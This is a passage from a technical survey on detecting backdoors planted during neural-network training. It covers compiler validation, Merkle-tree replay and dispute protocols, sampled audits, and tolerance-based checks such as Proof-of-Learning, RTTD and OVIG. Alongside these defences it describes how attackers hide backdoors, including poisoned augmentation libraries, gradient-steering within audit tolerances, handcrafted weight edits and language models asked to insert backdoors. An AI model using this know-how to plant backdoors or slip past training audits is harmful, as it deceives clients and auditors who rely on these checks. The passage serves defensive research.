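Translation validation checks each translation separately, by proving that the compiled program does the same thing as the original. Verified compilation proves once that the compiler translates every program correctly. Clifford and colleagues list earlier work on both methods for ordinary software, and warn that the tools used for such proofs also need checking.

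Either method could in principle stop ImpNet. The backdoor makes the compiled model behave differently from the original on some inputs, so no correct proof could show that the two are equivalent on all inputs, however rare the trigger. Translation validation suits this case especially well because the client doesn't have to trust the compiler. But the validator needs an exact mathematical description of both the model and the compiled GPU code, which existing tools provide only in part.

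The attack on honest compilers is harder to handle. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a compiler simplifies

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad\text{to}\quad 0.1x + 0.2$$

The change that activates the backdoor makes no difference in exact real-number arithmetic, so a validator that ignores rounding would accept it. Requiring identical bits would also reject benign compilations, since every compilation Chen and colleagues measured introduced some difference.

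Allowing a small difference works only if the limit holds for all inputs. If compilation changes each class's score by at most $\delta$, it can't change the prediction when the two highest scores differ by more than $2\delta$. Measuring the difference on ordinary photographs doesn't establish this limit, because in the attack the difference becomes large only when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues say that one validation method for machine-learning compilers covers only certain transformations and is mainly for finding logical errors, so it can't yet solve this problem.

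A compiler could instead keep every floating-point operation in its original order. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, preserves floating-point results this way, but it doesn't target GPUs. A machine-learning compiler that did the same would lose some of the speed that compilation is meant to provide.

A simpler partial solution is for the company to run its tests and backdoor detectors on the compiled model, record the file's hash and deploy exactly that file on the same type of hardware. This removes the difference between the model it checked and the model it uses, though the tests could still miss a trigger. The training specification should also fix the compiler's version, file hash and settings.

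### Specifying the procedure instead of the model

The most serious objection to verification is that nobody can yet write a specification for a model without a backdoor. The company might require that adding a small pattern to a photograph never changes the answer. But adding a small weapon or wound can make a harmless picture violent, which should change the answer, so the specification would have to distinguish these from triggers. The specification for the film-review model that always praised Ed Wood's films would have to define a fair opinion of his work.

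The robustness proof in TorchLean avoids this problem by covering only tiny changes to particular test images, of at most 0.02 per pixel. A coloured square usually changes some pixels by far more than that, so a model could pass and still contain the backdoor.

The undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues also sets a theoretical limit. If their assumption holds, no efficient checker that sees only the model, the data and the random draws can tell honest classifiers from backdoored ones. A proof that the draws came from the agreed seed still rules out the backdoor, because it concerns how the trainer made the model.

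For the photo company, a specification of the procedure could require that:

- the order, masks and augmentation draws match the declared generator;
- augmentation leaves labels unchanged, unless the specification gives an exact rule for changing them;
- the loss is the declared formula applied to the current batch, with no other terms;
- each update follows the declared optimizer;
- nothing else changes the weights.

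Together, these requirements rule out the second objective in the loss, the rotation backdoor that changes labels, and the dropout attacks, without requiring a definition of a backdoor. The last requirement is probably the hardest to prove in Python because it applies to every package in the process.

The objection still applies to what the model learns from the data. If someone has put the coloured square on some of the 50,000 photographs and labelled them harmless, a perfectly verified program will still produce a model with the backdoor. The same is true if the starting model was poisoned. A proof is therefore much more useful to a client who trusts its data but not its software than to one who downloaded both.

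### Whether AI-written proofs change the cost

By late 2026, AI models could solve research-level mathematical problems, so writing thousands of lines of routine proof is probably no longer the main obstacle. The proof assistant checks every step, so it matters little who wrote the proof. There is still little direct evidence of how much AI helps with verifying training programs. Bryant and colleagues report trying to use generative AI to adapt their proofs to floating-point arithmetic, but they give no results. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the effort needed to verify a training program with and without AI.

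Cheaper proofs make the assumptions behind them more important. Selsam and colleagues point out that the harmless-looking rule $x/x = 1$, without the condition that $x$ isn't zero, leads to

$$0 = 0 \cdot 1 = 0 \cdot \frac{0}{0} = \frac{0 \cdot 0}{0} = \frac{0}{0} = 1$$

Once a system accepts this, it can prove any statement. An early version of Certigrad deliberately left out some conditions because an honest developer was very unlikely to exploit the gap by accident. A dishonest trainer might exploit it on purpose, and an AI model that searches for any proof the checker will accept might find it without anyone intending that. The auditor should therefore list every assumption a proof uses and reject any that aren't standard.

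Someone also has to check that the specification expresses what the client wants. Comparing a client's request with a formal specification is much like comparing a paper with its code, so the *SciCoQA* results suggest that models from early 2026 couldn't do this check reliably. A mistake here is particularly serious because the proof will then show that the program meets the wrong requirement.

It therefore makes sense to start with the parts that have short specifications. A shuffle and a mask generator take only a few lines to specify, involve no rounding, and make the random choices that dropout and ordering attacks manipulate. Many training programs could use the same verified component, so the proof wouldn't have to be repeated for each one. A proof of the whole program would also need a formal model of Python, the GPU kernels and the compiler, and writing proofs faster doesn't show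 that such a model matches the real machine.

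## Replaying a run exactly and locating a deviation

A proof about the training program doesn't show that the trainer ran it. If the run is repeatable, an auditor can confirm that the trainer did by replaying it and getting the same final weights. A mismatch shows that either the trainer or the auditor departed from the specification, but not which one, and the photo company can't repeat 50,000 steps itself to find out. The auditor therefore has to show where the two runs diverged, in a way that someone with little computing power can check.

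### Committing to every checkpoint

The trainer first needs to commit to its whole run, so that it can't change its account later. A Merkle tree does this with a single hash. The trainer hashes the checkpoint after each step, then combines the hashes in pairs:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = \text{Hash}(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}})$$

The trainer repeats this until one hash remains, the root. Changing any checkpoint changes every hash above it, so the 32-byte root commits the trainer to all of them. To prove later which checkpoint belonged to step 31,207, the trainer reveals that checkpoint and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For 50,000 steps that is 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. Anyone can recompute the root from the checkpoint and these hashes.

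Each hash has to cover everything needed to resume the run from that checkpoint, as it does in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Srivastava and colleagues hash only the weights, so a trainer could alter the optimizer's running averages at one step without changing the hash. Both parties would then enter the next step with matching hashes but different states, and nobody could tell whose was right.

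The hashes take up little space compared with the checkpoints. If the company's network has 23 million weights and the optimizer keeps one average for each, a checkpoint takes about 184 megabytes, and all 50,000 would take 9.2 terabytes. The trainer can instead keep one checkpoint per pass through the data, about 18 gigabytes in total, and recreate the others if a dispute arises.

### Finding the first disagreement

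The auditor repeats the training and builds a second tree. If the roots match, so does every checkpoint. If they differ, the parties compare the two hashes just below the root. Different left-hand hashes mean that the first disagreement lies in the first half of the run. If the left-hand hashes match, it lies in the second half. The parties then do the same one level down. Here is the search for a run of eight steps in which the trainer tampered with step 6:

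| Round | Steps covered by the left-hand hash | Result | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Match | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | Differ | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 | Match | 6 |

Each round halves the range, so a run of $n$ steps needs about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The company's run needs 16 rounds, and a run of a million steps needs 20, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. The trainer can't mislead the search by inventing hashes, since each pair it reveals must combine to give the hash above.

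Only the first differing hash is evidence of a fault, because the steps after it start from the wrong weights. Steps 7 and 8 in the example also have different hashes, even if the trainer computed them correctly.

### What the judge recomputes

After the search, the parties agree on the state after step 5 but disagree on the state after step 6. The judge confirms the hash of the agreed checkpoint, runs step 6 from it as specified and hashes the result. A party whose hash doesn't match is at fault. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the judge can penalise the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. If the trees contain only one checkpoint per pass, the company's search takes seven rounds, but the judge has to rerun 500 steps.

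A dishonest trainer might refuse to answer. Srivastava and colleagues treat a trainer that doesn't reveal a requested hash in time as having failed the audit. *TAO* (2025), which describes a similar dispute game for a neural network's outputs, sets a time limit for each round and freezes a deposit from the party under challenge. An auditor who stops answering should also lose the complaint, or auditors could make false accusations without consequence. The contract should say in advance which auditors the trainer must accept, because a provider that fine-tunes its own secret model may be unwilling to show the weights to most of them.

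The client can hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a false run. For this to work, honest machines must produce exactly the same results, using either a fixed order of additions or the rounding logs described earlier. Otherwise, the search would find a rounding difference near the start of almost every honest run.

### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

The judge may not have enough memory to run even one step of training a large language model, since a checkpoint can take many gigabytes and running the step needs still more. Verde, the protocol for which Arun and colleagues built RepOps, therefore continues the search inside the step. The client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, a referee, who may be the client, settles the dispute in two phases.

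The first phase finds the step. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, so Verde avoids hashing after every step. Each trainer saves $N$ checkpoints spread over the run and sends their hashes. The referee picks out the interval in which the hashes first diverge, and the trainers rerun it with $N$ more closely spaced checkpoints. They continue until the interval is a single step. The share of the run they have to repeat is at most

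$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

With $N = 100$, searching a million steps takes three rounds instead of 20, and each trainer repeats about 1% of the run. Halving the interval each round would require repeating as much as the whole run. However, a large $N$ needs more storage, and 100 copies of the 8-billion-weight model take a few terabytes.

The second phase finds the operation. Each trainer lists every operation in the disputed step, including the gradient calculations and the optimizer's update. An entry gives the operation's type, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ and then proceeds according to the difference:

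- If the type or connections differ, the referee compares them with the client's model. An undeclared second objective in the loss would show up here as extra operations.
- If an input differs, the referee traces it to its source. For a value from the starting checkpoint, the honest trainer can supply a Merkle proof. For a value from an earlier operation, the referee looks up that operation's output, on which both trainers have already agreed.
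- If only an output differs, the referee recomputes the operation. This would catch a dropout mask that doesn't follow from the seed, provided the list treats drawing the mask as an operation.

In Verde, a checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over these entries, so a trainer can't commit to one calculation in the first phase and present another in the second. Recomputing a single operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

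Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If they all cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong result. If they all cheat in the same way, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they used the same data centre. Shared software is just as much of a problem, because honest trainers could all install the same compromised package.

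Running two trainers takes at least twice as much computation as running one, and making the arithmetic repeatable adds more. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times that of ordinary training. Their measurements for a Llama model with a billion weights imply about 3.3 times on an A100 and 9.5 times on the older T4.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two competing parties to decide which of two finished models is more accurate. If one party is honest, the verifier has to look up the true answer for only one input. Comparing accuracy can't replace replaying the training run, because a model with a backdoor may be as accurate as a clean one.

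### Replaying only some of the steps

In all these disputes, someone other than the original trainer has to repeat the entire run. This would take one H100 more than three and a half years for Open-1B, the repeatable language model of Donaghy and colleagues. They therefore published a hash of every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, so that many auditors can each replay a small part. Hashing every step reduced training speed by 22%. The auditors will have checked only a sample until they have replayed the whole run between them.

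A short derivation shows how much a sample can miss. Call a step false if the declared program, starting from the recorded state before the step, doesn't produce the recorded state after it. If the auditor replays each step independently with probability $p$, one false step escapes with probability $1-p$, and $k$ false steps all escape with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Chance of missing all of them at $p$ = 1% | At $p$ = 10% | Share of steps to replay for a 95% chance of detection |
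|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically zero | 1% |

Replaying randomly chosen steps works well against a trainer who cheats to save money. If a provider skipped 1% of the company's steps, 500 steps would be false, and replaying a random 1% of all the steps would miss every false one in fewer than one run in a hundred.

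Checking only a sample of steps works badly against poisoning, which may need very few steps. Three to five matched batches were usually enough for the backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues, and the neuron separation attack needed about six images on CIFAR-10. A 1% sample would miss attacks of this size about 95% of the time. The effect on the weights can last for the rest of the run, but Xia and colleagues note that later steps can still be valid, because the trainer computes them correctly from the altered weights. Comparing every logged mask and batch with the seed wouldn't reliably catch these attacks either, because the log may be false.

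The formula also assumes that the trainer can't predict which steps the auditor will replay, so the trainer has to commit to its records before the auditor chooses the steps. *SciCheck* (2026), for instance, picks segments using random numbers generated only after the trainer has recorded the root of its Merkle tree.

An auditor may be able to catch a deviation with fewer samples by concentrating on steps that look unusual. ReplayAudit ranks steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, and takes about 80% of its sample from the top 15%. Xia and colleagues tested this on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights. Each run had five false steps. When the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, 19 samples gave a 90% chance of picking at least one, compared with 74 for random sampling. When the trainer had skipped the updates instead, the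 ranking did worse than random sampling in two of three runs and needed 92 samples.

Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The trainer also supplies the figures used for the ranking. When the researchers replaced the figures for the false steps with ordinary-looking ones, the ranking again needed 92 samples. An auditor can detect a false report about a step by replaying it, but has to pick that step first.

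Sampling also saves less work than it seems to, because each replay has to start from a saved checkpoint and so can include steps that weren't sampled. In one test, checking all 100 steps of a short run separately meant replaying 395 steps. For a run as small as the photo company's, it would be simpler and safer to replay everything once from the beginning, which takes about as much compute as the original training.

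### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the random replays onto the trainer's own machine. A recording program runs alongside the training and does the following at each step:

1. Before the update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
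3. It derives a random number from the records and a secret, and uses it to decide whether to replay the step. The main tests replayed 1% of steps.
4. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and then changes the signing key.

Each record contains the hash of the one before, so removing or reordering records breaks the chain. The fingerprints at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next. The verifier checks the chain, the starting state and the final model without repeating any training.

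The fingerprint of the weights has to be fast to compute, so it begins with a low-rank sketch. The program multiplies each weight matrix $W$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, and hashes the product $WQ$. A change $\Delta$ to the weights leaves the sketch unaltered only if

$$\Delta Q = 0$$

If $Q$ has $l$ columns, any $l$ of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent. A change that satisfies the equation must therefore alter at least $l+1$ weights in every row of $W$ that it touches. With 20 columns, that means at least 21 weights per row. Editing only a few weights between two records will therefore change the sketch. But an edit within a step becomes part of the recorded result, so only a replay of that step can reveal it.

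On a model with 2.02 billion weights split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The overhead is low partly because the replays run on the trainer's hardware, so different machines don't have to produce the same results.

Liu and Sharma report that detection is nearly certain when a trainer alters as much data as earlier work found sufficient for poisoning. However, their tests spread the altered data evenly over the run. By the formula above, a trainer who put all of it into ten steps would escape detection about 90% of the time.

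The proven guarantee is weaker still for changes that leave the sketch unaltered. A replay compares the sketches, the optimizer states and one randomly chosen weight. If a change alters $G$ of the model's $M$ weights and nothing else, the probability of missing it at that step is

$$1 - p\,\frac{G}{M}$$

which is close to 1 when $G$ is small. Such changes may be hard to exploit in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to change a smaller model's behaviour on chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same, and the sketch still exposed every attempt they plotted.

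The certificate is evidence that one fixed update program, applied to the recorded batches, produced the model from the given starting state. It also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data. The trainer can keep the update program secret and publish only its hash. Liu and Sharma limit the program's size so that it can't contain a hidden dataset, but a second objective in the loss takes only a few lines of code and could fit within that limit. The certificate also doesn't rule out a poisoned starting model.

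All of this depends on a recording program that runs on a machine the trainer controls. The formal proof assumes a cryptographically secure way to show that the program ran correctly. To save time, the working system instead protects the keys and checks the rest of the software with an obfuscated virtual machine, a program whose code is deliberately hard to read. Liu and Sharma describe the claim that the trainer can't imitate, copy or modify this program as an engineering assumption, and their protection of the surrounding Python code as best-effort. A trainer who extracted the keys could presumably sign records of a run that never took place. Because the trainer has plenty of time to study a program on its own machine, the client should put more trust in a replay on an auditor's machine.

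### Backdoors added after training

A trainer can also run every step honestly and then change the weights before sending the file. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) did this without any further training. They looked for units that hardly affected accuracy, adjusted weights so that these units responded strongly to a trigger, and strengthened their connections to the attacker's label. Across four image datasets, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time and accuracy fell by less than 3%. The attacker doesn't need the training data, only a small set of similar images.

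AI models can now make such edits from a written instruction. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of other networks and asked them to add a backdoor. The language models had no task data and couldn't run the networks or compute gradients. All five succeeded on a small digit classifier, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, with a trigger that worked every time. It changed six weights in the digit classifier and 0.02% of the 494 million weights in a news classifier, whose accuracy fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%.

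Further training won't necessarily remove a backdoor of this kind. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadEdit, a method that needs about 15 samples to give a language model a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), an edit as small as flipping a single bit can be enough to create a backdoor.

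The delivered weights therefore have to match the final checkpoint exactly. The client should hash the file and use the Merkle path to check that this hash belongs to the last declared step. Otherwise a trainer that stopped early could deliver a genuine checkpoint from halfway through. Hashing the weights separately within each checkpoint lets the client make this check without the optimizer state. If the client wants the weights in a smaller number format, the specification should include the conversion, and the auditor should repeat it.

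This check doesn't help if the trainer edits the weights during the last step and commits to the edited version as the final checkpoint. The file then matches that checkpoint, and the run contains only one false step, which a 1% sample misses 99% of the time. An auditor who samples should therefore also replay the last few steps. Sampling can still miss an earlier edit that survives the remaining training, and only a full replay is certain to find it.

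### When the declared program is malicious

Even a full replay compares the run only with its own specification. Suppose the declared program computes each state from the previous one and the batch:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, B_t)$$

The trainer and the auditor start from the same state and apply the same $f$ to the same batches. If $f$ is repeatable, their states match after the first step and therefore after every later step. This is true even if $f$ plants a backdoor.

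Suppose the company's script imports an augmentation library that contains the rotation backdoor of Rance and colleagues, with "harmless" as the attacker's label. The specification lists the library with its correct hash, and both parties install it. All 50,000 checkpoints match, the delivered file matches the last one, and the model labels any rotated violent photograph "harmless". Verde's referee would have no dispute to resolve, and Training Witnesses would issue a valid certificate.

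The same applies to data. Xia and colleagues don't aim to detect attacks that use harmful data the trainer has declared. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model but shows with certainty which ones may be present. This is true only in that the audit establishes which code and data to examine. Someone still has to examine them, which is a lot of work when a model such as Open-1B trains on 400 billion tokens.

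The auditor can catch some malicious libraries by using a separate implementation for the replay, as with the random draws. The search then finds the first step where the two implementations differ. Outside the random draws and labels, though, the second implementation would also have to round the same way as the first.

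## Judging a replay that matches only approximately

Many trainers will not accept the slowdown of an exactly repeatable run, and an auditor may not have the trainer's type of GPU. In either case, the replayed weights differ slightly from the recorded ones even if everyone is honest. The auditor therefore has to set a tolerance, and an attacker's changes to the weights pass if they stay within it.

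### False rejections and missed attacks

A false rejection happens when the auditor rejects honest work. A missed attack happens when the auditor accepts tampered work. Suppose the auditor replays the photo company's run one pass at a time and measures the distance between the replayed and recorded weights. For honest passes the distance averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For passes with a particular attack it averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both are normally distributed, the error rates are as follows:

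| Tolerance | Honest passes rejected | Honest 100-pass runs with at least one rejection | Tampered passes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16% | Practically all | 2% |
| 1.4 | 2.3% | 90% | 9% |
| 1.6 | 0.13% | 13% | 25% |
| 1.8 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 50% |

With a tolerance of 1.4, which looks reasonable for a single pass, the auditor would reject nine out of ten honest runs. Raising the tolerance to 1.8 would nearly eliminate false rejections, but the auditor would then miss half of the tampered passes.

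Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) proved in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that accepting a given share of honest steps requires a minimum tolerance, and that limiting the share of false steps accepted sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no tolerance meets both requirements. In the example, rejecting at most 0.13% of honest passes requires a tolerance of at least 1.6, while missing at most 10% of tampered passes requires one below about 1.42.

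The table also assumes that the attacker ignores the tolerance. An attacker who knows the tolerance can weaken the change until it fits, so the protection depends on how much harm a change of that size can do. Small changes can also add up, because each replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint. With a tolerance of 1.4, a trainer that pushed the weights in the same direction in every pass could in principle move them by up to 140 over the run, though ordinary training might undo some of that movement.

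### Comparing weights

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, compared the weights directly. The trainer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps and logs the hyperparameters and the examples in each batch. The auditor starts from the checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ has to be larger than any honest replay error and much smaller than a reference distance, which is the distance between two models trained independently on the same data.

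With ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.001 of the reference distance. Replaying all 200 passes over the data at once gave an error of 0.955, so the two models were almost as far apart as unrelated ones, even though they had the same starting weights and batches. Using PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error only to 0.569. The auditor therefore has to replay short segments.

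Proof-of-Learning was meant to show that someone had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. Later research found that a dishonest party could produce false proofs with little computation, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). One reason, which *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, is that a distance reduces millions of weights to a single number, so several different checkpoints can lie within the tolerance. A forger can use this room to make up a training history. Another reason is that the auditor replayed only the largest updates in each pass to save work, which let a forger influence which updates the auditor saw.

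The first published forgery worked only with loose settings, such as a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance after 100 steps. Fang and colleagues then found cheaper forgeries that worked across settings. They also suggested a better tolerance, which depends on the size of the recorded update $g$ and the replayed update $g'$:

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this check stopped every attack known at the time. It also keeps the angle between the two updates below 60 degrees, but they can still differ considerably. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

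Proof-of-Learning counts a forgery as a success only if it takes less computing than honest training. This is a more basic problem for the photo company, because a provider that wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to do as much computing as honest training requires, or more.

### Looking for traces of the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal for their method, Proof-of-Training-Data, which should withstand any attacker with a feasible amount of computing. It relies on memorisation, since models tend to do better on examples they have just trained on. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, give a formula for how well a model with weights $W$ has memorised an example $d$:

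$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

The auditor calculates how much $M$ changed between two checkpoints, both for the examples the trainer claims to have used and for held-out examples. The auditor then finds the share of claimed examples whose change falls below the 10th percentile of the held-out changes. If the model was trained on the claimed examples, this share should be far below 10%. A share close to 10%, which is the share for held-out examples by definition, suggests that the model was not trained on them.

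This test requires no replay, so rounding hardly matters. But it only measures whether the model learned from the declared data, so a model that also learned a second objective could pass.

### Comparing several providers

RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect) comes from the 2025 paper that showed how a lower learning rate can hide a backdoor. The client has one provider train the whole model and has other providers repeat some segments of the run. Honest providers should return similar models, and a provider that planted a backdoor should return one that is noticeably different.

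Jia and colleagues compare the models' behavior rather than their weights. Their preferred measure, Zest, hides parts of some reference images and records how each model's answers change. The client calculates the Zest distance between every pair of models and looks for the tightest cluster of distances. With 16 providers, eight of them honest, there are 120 pairs, and the 28 pairs in which both providers are honest should form the cluster. A statistical test then checks whether enough of a provider's distances belong to that cluster.

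In 15 experiments with these numbers, RTTD classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. The malicious providers used eight different backdoor attacks, and RTTD missed none of them. Its one error was rejecting one of the 120 honest providers. Jia and colleagues note that a stricter significance level would have avoided this error, but they chose the stricter level after seeing the result.

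The method assumes that the providers don't collude and that no two of them plant the same backdoor. In one test, a client with only three providers sent each of them the same job five times, and the malicious provider returned five identical backdoored models. RTTD still identified that provider, because ten of the 15 models came from honest ones. If there are at least as many colluding providers as honest ones, the colluders' models could form the cluster and make the honest providers' models look suspicious. A compromised package that the providers share could have the same effect, as with the competing trainers in Verde.

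The main test also needs about six honest providers, however many there are in total. If the company had 16 providers repeat one of its 100 passes, the 15 extra copies would take 7,500 steps, or 15% more computing. The check would cover only 1% of the run, so it would miss an attack confined to a different pass. An honest provider that continues from a backdoored checkpoint also passes the test. This is fair to the provider, but it means a later check doesn't reveal earlier tampering.

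Jia and colleagues also tried to fool the method by training the backdoor at a lower learning rate. This worked when the client compared weights, but not when it used Zest, even if the attacker knew the reference images. However, Zest works only for classifiers, so a client that orders a text generator would need another measure.

### Comparing gradients

OVIG goes back to replay but compares gradients instead of weights. Su and colleagues designed it for fine-tuning existing models. Before training, the client publishes the whole task, including the seeds, the data order and the tolerance. The trainer saves a checkpoint every $s$ steps and commits to all of them. After the trainer has committed, a random draw decides which intervals a committee of auditors will replay.

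An auditor who replays an interval ends up with weights $\tilde W$, while the trainer's checkpoint contains $\hat W$. The auditor calculates the gradient of the declared loss at both, on the same batch and the same machine, and takes the difference for each weight $j$:

$$\Delta_j = \left| \nabla_j L(\tilde W) - \nabla_j L(\hat W) \right|$$

A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. If the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving the weights by 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.1 in the first direction and 0.0001 in the second. The comparison is therefore more sensitive to changes that matter for the declared task.

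OVIG also sorts the differences and checks them at 23 percentiles, in absolute and relative terms, and every value has to stay below a boundary. A single distance wouldn't distinguish a difference of 0.01 on each of 10,000 weights from a difference of 1 on a single weight, because both give a Euclidean distance of 1.

To set the boundary, someone trains honestly for a short time and replays the run on ten GPU types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The boundary is based on the largest honest difference for each weight, which Su and colleagues multiplied by three for the attack tests. Honest differences are usually largest early in training, so a boundary set then causes few false rejections later. It also lets an attacker make larger changes without being rejected later in the run, when other training is less likely to undo them.

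Su and colleagues calibrated the boundary on 100 steps and tested it, without multiplying it, on the next 3,000. It rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps across language, image and image-generation models. They then multiplied boundaries by three and reused them with different data, text lengths, trained layers and GPUs. The false rejection rate averaged 0.055% and was highest, at 1.1%, when they applied a boundary from mathematics problems to general instructions.

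These rates are for single intervals. If the committee opens 25 intervals and the errors are independent, it would reject about 1.4% of honest runs at the average rate and 24% at the highest. A client with new data should therefore pay for a new calibration.

### Attacks on OVIG and the earlier methods

Su and colleagues first tested four ways to cheat: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating in lower precision and altering the input. OVIG detected every tampered interval, even with checkpoints 4,000 steps apart. When the auditor replayed one step at a time, the typical difference ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the boundary.

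A harder test used an attacker who knew the boundary. At each step, the attacker added a second gradient that pushed the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen example:

$$G_{\text{attack}} = G_{\text{honest}} + \lambda\, G_{\text{target}}$$

The attacker made $\lambda$ as large as the check allowed, up to 1. The 100 targets were the correct answers the model had been least certain about, so they were the easiest to change. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 answers for Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, and all 100 for an image classifier and a text classifier, but it changed none under OVIG.

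The attack ran for only 100 steps, after which a typical Qwen3-4B target under OVIG had moved about 0.0014% of the way to a changed answer. If this effect grew evenly over a million steps, the target would still get only about 14% of the way. The estimate is rough, and longer intervals may need a looser boundary, but it makes slow accumulation look less worrying for this kind of attack.

The next table shows the same attack on Qwen3-4B under all four methods.

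| Method | Largest $\lambda$ that passed, by order of magnitude | Answers changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | 1 | 86 |
| RTTD | 0.1 | 64 |
| Proof-of-Learning, one step at a time | 0.0001 | 0 |
| OVIG, one step at a time | 0.000001 | 0 |

Proof-of-Learning did much worse when the checkpoints were further apart. With 2,000 steps between them, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets for Qwen3-4B and the image classifier, and on 11 for the text classifier. The attack still never succeeded against OVIG.

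Su and colleagues built simplified versions of the three earlier methods for this comparison. Their RTTD, for example, used seven servers and segments of ten steps, while the original used 16 servers and about 2,000 steps. They also changed single answers, whereas RTTD looks for backdoors. The 64 successes therefore don't contradict the 99.6% detection rate, but they suggest that comparing behaviour is a poor way to find very narrow changes.

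### What OVIG costs and leaves out

For a run of a million steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. With a committee of five auditors replaying 5% of the intervals, verification added 14.3% to the computation, not counting calibration. The detection results apply only to intervals that the committee replays, so a single tampered interval escapes detection 95% of the time.

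Su and colleagues rely on money to cover this gap. The trainer pays a deposit and loses it if an audit fails. If $R$ is the price of the job, $L$ the penalty, $p$ the chance of catching a cheat, $q$ the chance of rejecting an honest run, and $V$ what the attack is worth to the trainer, honesty pays only if

$$(p - q)(R + L) > \text{training costs saved} + (1-p)V$$

With $p = 5\%$, $q = 0.5\%$ and a backdoor worth 10,000 dollars, the price and penalty together must exceed about 211,000 dollars, even if the attack saves no training costs. If $q$ is as large as $p$, no penalty is enough. Deposits therefore work better against a provider that wants to save computing time than against one that wants violent images to pass a filter. For a run as short as the photo company's, the auditor can open every interval.

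Su and colleagues leave attacks on the optimizer state out of scope, although an attacker can steer later updates by altering the stored averages of past gradients. OVIG checks this state for consistency, but its calibrated boundary covers only gradients. The method also assumes that the calibration is honest, that most auditors are honest and that the trainer acts in its own financial interest. It gives the auditors access to the data. In most Qwen3-4B tests, only about 25 million of the model's weights were trainable, although about a billion were trainable in one test of honest replays.

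OVIG can also detect only changes that affect the gradients. If a ReLU unit stays off for every photograph in the comparison batch, someone could change its outgoing connections without changing any gradient, because the gradients for the unit's weights are zero both before and after the change. The handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues used units that matter little for ordinary images, and in OVIG the trainer knows the comparison batch in advance. The auditor should pick a new batch after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, and compare the weights as well.

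To save time, the auditor can also check a random sample of weights. A sample of 200,000 made the calculation 207 times faster and hardly changed the percentiles. But each of the 25 million weights has only a 0.8% chance of being in the sample, so this check would probably miss an edit to a few weights.

### Whether small differences are harmless

A tolerance makes sense only if models that differ within it behave alike. Even models with identical weights can give different answers on different hardware. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered already trained image classifiers so that a chosen picture, which contained no trigger, got one label on one GPU and a different label on another.

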